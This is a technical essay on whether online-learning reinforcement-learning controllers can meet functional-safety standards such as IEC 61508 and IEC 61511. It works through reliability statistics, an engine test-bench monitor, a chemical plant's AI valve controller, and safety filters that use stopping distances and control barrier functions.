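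Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, because the frequent faults appeared early and the rest took longer and longer to find. A bad fix can also do unlimited harm. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the program for a long time afterwards, and an online learner makes its next change long before such a run could finish.

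They claim only that nobody would know a system was this reliable until after a great deal of use, not that nobody could build one. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Part 3 of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, while Part 7 acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

Testing is still possible at the lower levels. A fleet of 100 frozen controllers could reach the SIL 1 figure in four months. If the controllers were updated daily and each version's hours were counted separately, the same fleet could not reach it.

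### Carrying confidence across an update

Restarting the count of test hours after every change may be too strict. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) write in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They argue that small changes rarely ruin a system, so earlier experience is still relevant, though less so. Some guidelines do allow such evidence, but Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024) finds in *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment* that they do not specify how much weight to give it.

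These researchers calculate the weight with conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts from a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Assessors can rarely justify a full prior, so in the conservative version they state only a few beliefs that the evidence supports. The researchers then take the most pessimistic result from all the priors consistent with those beliefs.

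Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, give an example. An assessor is 99% sure that the old version of a safety function fails on at most one demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse. The probability that both beliefs are true is at least 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89. In the worst case, the new version fails on every demand if either belief is false, so its expected probability of failure is

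0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 ≈ 0.111

Ten demands without a failure rule out a version that always fails, and the worst-case figure drops to 0.005. After 1,000 demands without a failure, it is 0.00104. It never falls below 0.001, because the assessor made no stronger claim about the old version.

Without the old evidence, an assessor could use a standard formula that assumes no prior knowledge and gives an expected failure probability of 1/(n + 2) after n demands without a failure. After ten demands this is 0.083, about 16 times the figure above. After 1,000 demands, the probability is about 0.001 with or without the old evidence. The old record therefore helps most just after a change. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024) also found this in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*.

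The 90% needs a justification independent of the old version's record. Salako and colleagues suggest several, such as removing a known fault or adding an independent monitor that can trigger the safety action. With the monitor, the new version should fail only on demands that the old one would also have failed.

The exact form of the belief matters too. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) examines a general belief that new versions are usually no worse than old ones. Under this belief, a very long clean record for the old version can eventually lower confidence in the new one, because an excellent old version is harder to match. This does not happen if the reason for expecting an improvement holds however good the old version was. Even then, before anyone tests the new version, the guaranteed confidence in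 it cannot exceed the confidence in the improvement.

An online learning step rarely comes with such a reason. It can raise the average reward and still worsen the response to rare events. Small doubts about each update also add up. If an assessor is 99.99% sure that each update is harmless, and the doubts are independent, the probability that 10,000 updates are all harmless is 37%. The Citation's controller updated its cost estimate 20 times a second, so it would make that many updates in a little over eight minutes. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues leave to future work the question of how to use experience accumulated over several changes. For now, their method suits a policy that engineers retrain offline once a year much better than one that changes all the time.

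Developers can also limit harm while evidence is scarce by starting with a small deployment and extending it as failure-free experience accumulates, a practice called "confidence bootstrapping". *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) cites an argument that this practice is inevitable for autonomous vehicles. The practice depends on good records, because logs with too little detail about failures can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. Their example log records the software version, but a log for an online learner would have to identify the parameters in use at every decision.

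### Limiting the size of each update

A designer could also limit how far one update moves the policy, so that evidence about the old policy still roughly applies. Suppose the policy chooses among a few actions with some randomness, and in every state the old and new policies can be made to choose the same action except with probability δ. Over N decisions, the chance that they ever act differently is at most Nδ, so the probability of a dangerous failure rises by at most that much.

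This guarantee is sound but very restrictive. A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. To keep the increase below one in a million per hour, δ has to be below about three in 100 billion, so the controller can barely learn. The increases also add up, and after 1,000 such updates the total permitted increase is one in 1,000 per hour.

The limit also has to hold in every state, including emergencies the controller has never encountered. But learning algorithms that restrict their updates typically enforce the restriction on average, over states they have visited. The calculation is also useless for a controller like the Citation's, where almost every update changes the elevator command slightly. For that kind of controller, the designer would need to know how large a change would make the control loop unstable, which requires a reliable model of the aircraft.

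### Simulated hours

Simulation can supply the test hours. A hundred computers, each running a simulator 1,000 times faster than real time, would complete 3 million hours in 30 hours and 3 billion in 3.4 years. Developers can save more time with importance sampling, which makes rare hazards more common in the simulation and gives each one less weight in the result. If skids occur 1,000 times more often in the simulation than in reality, each simulated skid is given a thousandth of its normal weight.

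Simulation also lets the developer repeat the controller's entire learning process thousands of times from the same starting point and count how often it ends in a dangerous policy, which no test of the current policy can reveal.

All these figures come from simulation, and they apply to the real world only if the simulator reproduces the rare events, how often they occur, and the sensor data from which the controller learns. The Citation team lacked accurate sensor models, and its controller seems to have learned from noise that the elevator worked in reverse. Butler and Finelli were also sceptical about accelerated testing of fast control systems, partly because checking whether each output is correct can take longer than producing it.

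Salako and colleagues describe a related method, stress testing, in which difficult situations occur more often than in normal use. If the system passes, it should do at least as well in easier conditions. But this assumes that the same system faces both environments. An online learner would adapt to the difficult situations, so the policy that passed the test might not be the one that runs later in ordinary traffic.

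### Testing the part that does not learn

The developer can also base the claim on a fixed protective layer that overrides the learner. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a vehicle's overall failure rate might stay roughly constant despite online learning if a conventional safety subsystem catches most of the learner's failures. They call this a first approximation because learning changes which failures the subsystem must catch.

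The required testing becomes manageable. To show at 95% confidence that an emergency brake fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 demands without a failure, and they can stage these demands. If the learner causes one demand every 100 hours, the rate of dangerous failures is below 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 per hour.

But if the learner starts braking later and causes a demand on the emergency brake every ten hours instead of every 100, the dangerous failure rate rises tenfold, even though the brake itself hasn't changed. The operator could detect this by counting demands, because there would be about 100 in 1,000 hours instead of ten, and could stop the learning long before a dangerous failure became likely.

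The multiplication also assumes that the brake is no more likely to fail when the learner makes a mistake than in the staged tests. An oily floor could both cause the mistake and lengthen the emergency stop. Butler and Finelli show how hard such linked failures are to detect, using redundant programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the programs failed independently, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal the link.

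## Learning outside the safety function: an engine test bench and a chemical plant

Reinforcement learning controllers already run real equipment where something else provides the protection. At RWTH Aachen University in Germany, one learned to control an experimental engine by trying commands on the engine itself. At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, another has controlled two valves on a distillation column since 2022, although it probably does not learn while running.

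### An engine that ignites without a spark

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Engine Control*, Bedei, Koch and colleagues (2025) used a half-litre, single-cylinder research engine. It ran with homogeneous charge compression ignition, in which a mixture of air, fuel and leftover exhaust gas ignites by itself when the piston compresses it. This combustion is efficient and clean but hard to control. The valves trap some hot exhaust gas in the cylinder, which warms the next mixture, so each combustion affects the next.

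If the mixture burns too fast, the pressure rises so steeply that it can damage the engine. The team limited the rise to 5 bar per degree of crankshaft rotation. If the mixture does not ignite properly, the engine misfires, which does no direct damage but can interrupt the run. A single command can cause either problem, and nobody knew beforehand exactly which commands would.

For each combustion cycle, the controller set how long to inject gasoline, how long to inject ethanol, and a valve setting that determines how much exhaust gas stays in the cylinder. It based these settings on the required load and on measurements from the previous cycle, such as the heat released and the steepest pressure rise. Engineers express the load as indicated mean effective pressure, the constant pressure on the piston that would do the same work per cycle. At 1,500 revolutions a minute, the controller had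 to update these settings every 80 milliseconds.

### How the controller learned

The learning algorithm, Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, is an actor-critic method for actions that can take any value in a range. The actor μ proposes one definite action in each state, and the algorithm adds random noise for exploration:

action = μ(state) + noise

The actor and critic learn as in the water-tank example, except that slowly changing copies of both networks estimate later rewards. This keeps the critic's latest errors from feeding straight back into its training. The algorithm also stores up to 50,000 past cycles and trains on random samples of them, which makes better use of the data and helps the networks retain what they learned earlier.

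Training ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small general-purpose computer, after each episode of consecutive engine cycles, so the policy changed only between episodes. The reward covered load tracking, steady combustion and efficiency, but the team gave the most weight to the pressure limit and to a penalty for proposing unsafe actions.

### A monitor built from measurements

A safety monitor checked every action before it reached the engine. To build the monitor, the team first measured where unsafe commands began. A measurement program started from a safe command and moved away in small steps, along fixed directions in the space of possible commands. When the engine misfired or exceeded the pressure limit, the program recorded the distance as the limit for that direction and turned back. Because combustion is partly random, the program refined each directional limit over repeated violations. It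 also kept separate directional limits for different timings of the previous combustion.

These measurements covered 68,000 cycles, about an hour and a half of running. The team found the limits by crossing them, which is acceptable only where a small violation does little harm.

During learning, the monitor measured how far each proposed action lay from the safe starting command. It then looked up the limits in the nearest measured directions and calculated the permitted distance:

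permitted distance = weighted average of the nearby limits + 0.15

Directions closer to the proposed action get more weight, as do limits based on more observed violations. Suppose the two directions that matter have limits of 0.6 and 0.8, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The weighted average is 0.65 and the permitted distance is 0.80. If the learner proposes an action at a distance of 1.1, the monitor pulls it back along the same line to 0.80 and the learner receives a penalty.

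The monitor ran on a separate real-time computer. The Raspberry Pi typically responded within 3 milliseconds, and the team allowed 9, which was enough in more than 99.9% of cycles. When a response came too late, the monitor served as the fallback.

This arrangement separates the learner from the safety monitor, but it does not prove that the system is safe. The monitor estimates limits between measured points, and the team chose the extra 0.15 from experience so that the learner could find the exact boundary through small violations. The monitor also intervened far too often to count as a rarely used safety function, so under IEC 61508 engineers would have to rate it by its dangerous failures per hour. Bedei and colleagues do not give that figure.

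### Results after two hours

At a load of 3 bar and for one range of combustion timings, 88.5% of the actions proposed early in training were outside the permitted region. The share fell to 53.2% after 12,500 cycles and 12.9% after 27,000, because the learner was avoiding the penalty. Its total reward levelled off after about 50,000 cycles, which took 1.1 hours of engine running, or about two hours including pauses for training and occasional misfires and valve faults.

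Bedei and colleagues compared the finished policy with a neural network they had trained on the 68,000 measured cycles to work out the right commands for a given load.

| Measure | Learned policy | Reference network |
|---|---|---|
| Typical load error (root mean square) | 0.1374 bar | 0.107 bar |
| Cycles above the pressure limit | 19 | 330 |
| Average excess over the limit of 5 bar per degree | 0.61 | 1.18 |
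| Thermal efficiency | 30.2% | 28.8% |

The learned policy followed the load slightly less accurately than the reference network, with an error of about 5% at 3 bar. It exceeded the pressure limit much less often, but the reference network could not take that limit into account, so the comparison gives little indication of how the learned policy would perform against a conventional controller designed to respect it. After training, the learned policy still broke the limit 19 times.

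### More ethanol and no monitor

The team then added a reward for getting 50% of the fuel energy from ethanol and let the finished policy continue learning for 120,000 cycles. This took the engine into a region that the measurement program had not explored. The monitor had no valid limits there, so the team switched the monitor off. Instead, they relied on changing the policy slowly and exploring less, with the initial noise reduced from 0.5 to 0.3.

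The typical deviation from the ethanol target fell from 35 percentage points to 4. Violations of the pressure limit fell from 159 in the first validation run to 4 in the last, while the load error rose from 0.139 to 0.237 bar. The starting policy had violated the limit only 19 times in the earlier comparison, so the counts evidently depend heavily on the test run.

Bedei and colleagues argue that switching off the monitor was feasible because the learner had already acquired a safe policy with the monitor's help. The result is encouraging for engine research, but it comes from one adaptation on one engine, and there was no evidence that the new region was safe until the learner had operated in it. A monitor based on past measurements is also unavailable when conditions move beyond what engineers have measured, which is the situation that makes online learning attractive.

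### What a car does not have

The paper suggests that the method could also suit autonomous vehicles, robots and aerospace systems. On the test bench, operators can shut the engine down at any moment, and a stopped engine is a safe state. Most of the other systems lack these advantages. For example, losing power while overtaking a lorry puts a car in more danger.

A test bench can also stand in a closed room with nobody nearby, so a violent combustion can damage a piston or a cylinder, which the laboratory can replace, without injuring anyone. People near a car on the road have not agreed to take part in an experiment and may not be able to get out of the way.

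In the laboratory, the team also held the intake air at 50°C, the coolant at 90°C and the intake pressure at normal atmospheric pressure. A car engine has to start in freezing weather and run at high altitude, and its limits would change with these conditions. Repeating the measurements for every combination of conditions would take far longer than an hour and a half.

### Two valves on a distillation column

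The Yokkaichi plant belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022 and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. It produces butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. A distillation column separates the butadiene from substances with similar boiling points, using waste heat from elsewhere in the plant and additional steam. The liquid in the column has to stay at the right level, but rain, snow and changes in air temperature disturb it. Conventional controllers could not compensate for these disturbances, so operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026).

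Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, proposed using Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, a reinforcement learning algorithm it developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The algorithm learned on a simulator of the plant and needed only about 30 trials, Yokogawa's vice president Kenji Hasegawa explains in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*. Engineers then checked the result against past operating data and live data from the plant.

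At first the controller only gave advice. Operators decided whether to follow each suggestion, and the design restricted suggestions to the equipment's permitted operating conditions, according to the *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), a Japanese government document from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes. Yoshiro Sakura, the plant's manager for production technology, told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that this period of human review lasted six months.

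Yokogawa (2022) announced that the controller had then operated the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. After a scheduled shutdown, the trial continued for about a year, through a seasonal temperature range of about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reported that steam use was 40% lower than under manual control and that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the system. By the time of Sakura's talk, it had been in use for more than four years without problems caused by the model. These accounts come from the supplier and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage of the talk.

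Yokogawa has since applied the algorithm at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several coordinated controllers there operate the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas, according to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025). Cook (2025) reports that they cut the use of steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) by 10 to 15% and power use by about 5%. As at Yokkaichi, Yokogawa trained the controllers on a simulator and assessed them before installing them. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* described the installation as still under detailed evaluation.

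### The protection that stayed in place

The Yokkaichi controller works through the plant's ordinary control system, within rule-based limits. The existing alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active, and operators can switch the AI off and return to conventional control. Sakura said the AI model was "never the only safety barrier". At Fadhili, Yokogawa likewise connected the controllers to the existing control system so the plant's safety functions would still apply.

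In its 2022 announcement, Yokogawa defines an "interlock" as a mechanism that prevents equipment from starting until certain conditions hold. Such a mechanism prevents mistakes at start-up but does not stop a running column that is overfilling. That requires a shutdown function, which the plant's staff seem to mean by "safety instrumentation" in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*.

The off switch also depends on operators recognising trouble. During the 35-day trial, some telephoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They have since become comfortable with it. But if the controller's normal behaviour looks strange, operators may find its mistakes harder to notice.

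Yokogawa's Hiroshi Tanoguchi says in Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023) that the companies also checked the model against government guidelines on AI reliability. Keiichiro Kobuchi, who started the project at Yokogawa, and Masataka Masutani, who headed production engineering at the plant's owner, had both served on a committee that drew up guidelines of this kind. IEC 61508 requires an independent assessment for safety functions, and a check by the supplier and the customer does not meet that requirement.

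### Frozen or still learning

The companies' descriptions of how the controller is maintained strongly suggest that its parameters are fixed in operation, though neither company says outright whether they can change. After the shutdown in early 2022, Yokogawa modified the model using operating data from the plant, and the new version went into use in April. Staff later said that they were building another model and could go "right back" to the current one if the new one did not work, which implies that the current model does not keep changing.

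According to Hasegawa, the model learned on the simulator, before installation. Some of the publicity suggests that it also learns in use. Yokogawa calls the system a "self-learning AI control model", and Hasegawa contrasts its capacity for self-learning with conventional models that staff have to keep updating. The 2023 announcement states that the same model could remain in use after the shutdown, which conflicts with the plant's history. On either account, people decided whether to keep or replace the model.

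The four years at Yokkaichi are therefore best treated as evidence for a policy trained offline, with occasional new versions. The published descriptions of Fadhili mention training only on the simulator.

*Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes going further. A network learns from a model of the process which input would be best for the current measurements, and a conventional controller keeps the actual input close to this recommendation. Because the model may not match the real plant, the paper proposes continuing to train the network on real measurements, inputs and rewards. Its case study is a model of a stirred-tank reactor with a varying feed temperature. In a working plant, this continued training would be online learning, which the record at Yokkaichi would not cover.

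### Control and protection under IEC 61511

IEC 61511 applies the principles of IEC 61508 to the process industries. It distinguishes the basic process control system, which keeps the plant at its normal operating point, from the safety instrumented system, which brings the plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. On a distillation column, the control system might continuously adjust valves to hold the liquid level. The safety system might have its own level sensor, logic and valve, and cut off the feed if the level gets too high.

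Unless the control system itself meets the standard's requirements, it must be separate enough that its faults cannot compromise the protection. The standard lets engineers count a function in the control system, such as an automatic response to a high level, as a layer of protection. However, they may claim that it reduces risk by a factor of ten at most, which means assuming that it fails at least once in ten demands. For a SIL 3 function in the safety instrumented system, they can claim a factor of more than 1,000.

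A second limit matters even more for a learning controller. When failures of the control system place demands on the protection system, engineers may not assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for the control system, however good its record is. That is about 0.09 failures a year, or one in eleven years, which engineers often round to one in ten years.

One demand in ten years is the most optimistic rate a plant may assume, and it cannot assume that rate for just any controller it installs. A learning controller can cause demands without any component failing, for instance by running the column close to its maximum level to save steam.

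### One demand a year instead of one in ten

Suppose the control system causes one dangerously high level in ten years, and the function that cuts off the feed fails once in 100 demands. The expected frequency of hazardous events is

0.1 demands a year × 0.01 = 0.001 a year

or one in 1,000 years. The plant then installs a learning controller that causes one high level a year:

1 demand a year × 0.01 = 0.01 a year

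or one in 100 years. As with the emergency brake and the late-braking learner, the risk rises tenfold although the safety function has not changed. To get back to the original figure, the plant would need a function that fails only once in 1,000 demands, which means moving from SIL 1 to SIL 2.

Here too, the multiplication assumes independent failures. If both used the same level sensor and it stuck at a low reading, the controller would keep filling the column and the protection would not react. Suppose one demand in 20 arose this way. The protection would fail on all of those and on 1% of the rest:

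0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.06

At one demand a year, this gives about 0.06 hazardous events a year, or one every 17 years. Separate sensors therefore reduce risk more than a modest improvement in either system would.

### Usage level C or D

The learning process controller in the calculation is outside the safety instrumented system, but it changes the demand rate, as did the warehouse truck that learned to brake late. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives such a change as its example for usage level C. Level D does not fit because it requires that the controller have no effect on the safety function.

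Level C would not rule out the offline training used for the controller at Yokkaichi, but it would rule out an online learner.

To argue for level D, the company running the plant would have to show that the demand rate stays within the original assumption whatever the controller learns. Restricting the valve positions helps but may not be enough. Suppose the permitted settings include a feed of 10 cubic metres an hour and an outflow of 9.5. If the column has room for 5 cubic metres between the target level and the level that triggers the shutdown, it reaches the shutdown level in ten hours with both valves still in their permitted ranges. A useful limit also has to depend on the current level in the column, as it does in safety filters, which keep the system inside a safe set.

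Engineers could also design the plant's protection for more demands from the start. If they assume one demand a year and install a SIL 2 function that fails once in 1,000 demands, a learner that causes one demand a year stays within that assumption. But they still need a reason to believe that the learner will not cause ten a year.

IEC 61511 requires operators to compare the actual demand rate with the one assumed in the risk assessment, but at these rates the comparison takes years. A controller that causes one demand a year has an 80% chance of causing at least two within three years, while one that causes a demand every ten years has a 4% chance. Two demands in three years would therefore be a strong warning, but by then the plant would have run about a 3% risk of a hazardous event. Smaller deviations give earlier warning. The Yokkaichi controller works within 5% of the target level,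 so staff could count how often the level leaves that band and investigate an increase long before the column needs to shut down.

The published accounts of Yokkaichi do not give the number of demands. Even if there were none in four years, the three-divided-by-time rule would show only that the rate was no higher than 0.75 a year, at 95% confidence. Showing that it was no higher than one in ten years would take 30 years without a demand.

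## A safety filter around a learning controller

A safety filter takes the current state of the equipment into account when it checks each command from the learner, unlike fixed limits on a distillation column's valves. It overrides or corrects any command that would take the equipment out of a safe set, which is a set of states in which a known control law can keep the equipment indefinitely without harm. The developer proves once that the filter keeps the equipment in this set, and in principle the proof still holds however often the learner changes.

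### A safe set from the stopping distance

Hess and colleagues demonstrate several filters on a vehicle that is 8 m from an obstacle and approaching it at 6 m/s. The brakes can slow it at no more than 5 m/s². The learned controller in the example never brakes.

A vehicle at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. It can therefore still avoid the obstacle if its distance d satisfies

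d ≥ v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10

The states that meet this condition form the largest possible safe set. At 6 m/s, its edge is at 36/10 = 3.6 metres.

The simplest filter is a switch. A monitor leaves the learner in control while the vehicle is inside the set and switches to a backup controller at the edge. The backup controller brakes as hard as it can. In the example, the vehicle coasts for 4.4 metres, starts braking 3.6 metres from the obstacle and stops 1.2 seconds later with no distance left.

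To prove that the vehicle never leaves the set, define h = d − v²/10, which is positive inside the set and zero at its edge. According to Nagumo's theorem, the vehicle stays inside if h does not fall at the edge, so dh/dt must be at least zero whenever h = 0. If the vehicle brakes at a rate b, then

dh/dt = −v + v × b/5

With b = 5 this is exactly zero, so the condition holds and the set is invariant. The set must also contain no harmful states. The backup controller must keep the vehicle inside the set despite every disturbance the developer has allowed for, such as wind, without needing more force than the brakes can deliver.

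A filter that switches at the wrong point gives no such guarantee. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) criticise a popular design that simulates the untrusted controller a short time ahead and switches if it predicts a collision. Because of inertia and delays, the backup controller may take over too late. With a look-ahead of half a second, the vehicle in the example would start braking 3 metres from the obstacle and hit it at about 2.4 m/s. The filter has to check whether the backup controller can still recover, which is a stricter test than whether the learner is about to crash.

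### Braking earlier and more gently

A control barrier function is a function like h that the filter also uses before the vehicle reaches the edge. With the settings that Hess and colleagues chose, the filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −2h

h may fall quickly while it is large, but it must level off as it approaches zero. For a vehicle coasting at 6 m/s, dh/dt is −6, so the condition holds as long as h is at least 3. At this speed h = d − 3.6, so the filter first intervenes at d = 6.6 metres. From then on it applies the command closest to the learner's that satisfies the condition. The braking builds gradually to a peak of about 4 m/s², whereas the switching filter jumps straight to 5 m/s².

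The factor of 2 is a design choice. With a factor of 5, the filter would intervene at 4.8 metres and brake harder. For many systems, a computer can find the right command at each step by solving a small optimisation problem. Finding a valid h is harder. There is no general method, as with the Lyapunov functions of adaptive controllers, and functions that engineers construct by hand are usually more restrictive than necessary.

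A predictive filter searches for a safe plan at each step, so it does not need a formula for the whole safe set. The plan is a sequence of commands that starts as close as possible to the learner's command, stays within all limits and ends in a small set of obviously safe states. In the example, the vehicle must no longer be moving towards the obstacle when the plan ends. The filter applies the first command of the plan and then plans again.

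Hess and colleagues' filter plans 1.5 seconds ahead, in 30 steps of 0.05 seconds. The vehicle may coast as long as it could still stop afterwards, so the filter starts braking at about 3.8 metres, almost as late as the switch. But braking at 5 m/s² for 1.5 seconds can remove only 7.5 m/s of speed, so at 8 m/s the filter would find no plan that stops the vehicle, even with a kilometre of empty road ahead. Planning further ahead solves this but takes more computation, and with complicated equipment the search may not finish in time.

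### How a filter reduces risk

Hess and colleagues connect filters to functional safety through a product of four factors:

risk = R × P(E) × P(C) × P(S)

R is how often the controller behaves hazardously. P(E) is the probability that this behaviour leads to a critical event, P(C) the probability that the system cannot bring the event under control, and P(S) the probability that an uncontrolled event causes severe harm. The developer has to keep the product of these four terms below the level acceptable for the hazard.

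A safety filter reduces P(C) by applying a safe command when necessary. Such a command always exists inside the safe set. Hess and colleagues conclude that a filter can ideally bring P(C) to zero, which would make the whole product zero however often the learner misbehaved. They say this requires accurate sensors, a certified safe set, and complete knowledge of the harmful states, the possible disturbances and the limits of the equipment. In practice, they write, a filter can only reduce P(C).

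Collins Aerospace's slides *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) claim, with less hedging, that a learned component may still contain surprises but the architecture around it ensures "no impact on system safety". If so, the learner would need no assurance of its own.

### A road that allows only 3 m/s²

Suppose the road is slippery and the vehicle can brake at only 3 m/s². The switching filter still assumes 5, so it still starts braking at 3.6 metres. The speed at the obstacle follows from

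v² = 6² − 2 × 3 × 3.6 = 14.4

and the vehicle hits it at about 3.8 m/s. The invariance condition now fails. At the edge of the set, dh/dt = −6 + 6 × 3/5 = −2.4, so the vehicle leaves the set although the backup controller is doing everything it can. It would have had to start braking at 6 metres.

The barrier filter starts braking 6.6 metres from the obstacle, but too gently. By the time it commands more than 3 m/s², the vehicle is only 3.5 metres away and still travelling at 5 m/s. It hits the obstacle at about 2 m/s. The predictive filter plans with the same wrong figure and fails too.

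The developer could design all three filters for a deceleration of 3 m/s². On a dry road the vehicle would then start braking up to 2.4 metres earlier than necessary, and the filters would still fail on a road that allowed only 2 m/s².

### Whether the learner needs assurance of its own

On the slippery road, the outcome does depend on the learner. A learner that slows down 10 metres before every obstacle would never need the filter, so the wrong figure in the filter would do no harm. But the learner in the example relies on the filter every time.

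The product of four factors shows how much this matters. Suppose a learner leaves the braking to the filter once in 100 hours, the road is too slippery for the filter on one in 1,000 of those occasions, and one collision in ten causes severe harm. Every such occasion counts as a critical event, so P(E) is 1 and the risk is

0.01 × 1 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ per hour

If P(C) is one in 1,000 and the learner comes to rely on the filter for braking ten times an hour, the risk rises a thousandfold, to 10⁻³ per hour. The change would not affect the risk if P(C) were exactly zero.

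Such a change is quite likely if the reward favours fast journeys, because late braking then scores better and learning pushes the policy towards the edge of the safe set. The engine researchers in Aachen countered this by penalising every unsafe action the policy proposed.

The claim that the learner needs no assurance is therefore true only for situations that the filter's model describes correctly. For all others, the developer needs evidence of how often the filter intervenes. This is much easier to provide than evidence that the learner itself is safe, because a simple counter can record it. But the learner would still belong to usage level C in ISO/IEC TR 5469, like any learner that changes the demand rate, and could not learn online.

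### What else the filter takes for granted

A filter protects only against hazards that the developer has identified and put into the model. The example contains one obstacle and no load. If the filter braked a warehouse truck at 5 m/s² with a tall pallet on its forks, the pallet might fall on someone. Hess and colleagues leave the search for hazards to the ordinary safety process.

The example also assumes perfect sensors. If the distance reading is half a metre too long and the brakes respond a tenth of a second late, during which the vehicle travels another 0.6 metres, braking starts at 2.5 metres and the vehicle hits the obstacle at 3.3 m/s even on a dry road. A filter with margins for both errors and for the slippery road would have to act at 7.1 metres, about twice the original distance. Margins do not help if a person steps out from behind a shelf 3 metres ahead, because the vehicle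 is outside the safe set before the filter can react. To stay inside the safe set, the vehicle would have had to drive past the shelf more slowly.

The filter's sensors, processor and brakes can also fail. The proof covers only the control law, so even with a perfect model, the developer cannot set the filter's probability of failure to zero in a safety integrity calculation.

The safe set is difficult to compute for equipment with many state variables. The most exact method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, treats the problem as a game in which one player chooses the commands and the other chooses the worst possible disturbances. A computer solves the game numerically over a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, a model with only distance and speed has 10,000 states, while an aircraft model with twelve variables has 10²⁴. Faster methods usually compute a smaller safe set,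 which makes the filter intervene more often than necessary.

A switching filter may also switch back and forth many times a second, as the backup controller moves the equipment away from the edge of the safe region and the learner regains control and drives it back. The designer can reduce this by keeping the backup controller in charge for longer each time, but the learner is then used less. Barrier functions largely avoid the problem because they correct the commands gradually.

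Hess and colleagues expect filters to reduce testing, but warn that certifying a safe set may take as much effort as validating the controller. If it does, a filter would save little effort for a controller that no longer learns. A filter looks more useful when the controller keeps learning, because the filter's proof stays valid after every update as long as the equipment and its surroundings match the model.

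### An aircraft cannot stop

An aircraft in flight cannot reach a safe state by stopping, as a ground vehicle usually can, so its filter needs a different backup. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a filter on VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. Its backup manoeuvre returns the aircraft to a normal condition such as level flight.

During the flight, the filter repeatedly simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state instead of computing the whole safe set in advance. The state is safe if the simulated aircraft stays within all limits and ends in a small set of conditions that the backup controller can maintain. As a simplified example, suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 m/s and can slow its descent at 20 m/s². As in the stopping-distance calculation, it loses 100²/(2 × 20) = 250 metres before it levels off, so it has to start the manoeuvre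 at least 250 metres above the minimum altitude.

As the aircraft approaches the edge of the safe set, the filter gradually blends the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ is 0 far from the edge, where the pilot has full control, and 1 when the backup controller has taken over completely. This method avoids some calculations that standard barrier functions require and that become very slow for detailed aircraft models.

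In 14 scenarios over five flights, the filter enforced limits on acceleration, altitude and the permitted flying area, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. Singletary and colleagues believe this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. But the filter supervised a human pilot, so the flights provide no direct evidence about a learned controller.

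Level flight is also safe only for a time, because it uses fuel and may lead towards a mountain. A more serious problem is that the filter could fail on damaged aircraft, where the Citation team hopes to use its learner. A backup manoeuvre designed for an intact aircraft may no longer work after the damage, but the simulation would still predict a successful recovery.

### Runtime assurance in aviation

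Aviation engineers call this kind of protection runtime assurance. F-16s already have a simple form of it for human pilots. When an automatic system predicts a collision with the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up.

ASTM International's standard F3269 covers runtime assurance. Its 2020 title referred to methods "to safely bound flight behavior" of unmanned aircraft that contain complex functions. Collins Aerospace treats a learned component as one of these complex functions. Monitors check it while it runs, and the aircraft switches to a safe alternative if they detect a problem. This approach suits a learning controller better than a standard based on tracing every line of code to a requirement, because the code of a neural network doesn't show what the network will do. The monitors and the backup still have to meet conventional requirements.

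NASA and the FAA have also looked for alternatives to the usual methods of assuring airborne systems. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* describes a study they sponsored that applied runtime assurance to a hypothetical flight and propulsion control system for an electric aircraft that takes off vertically.

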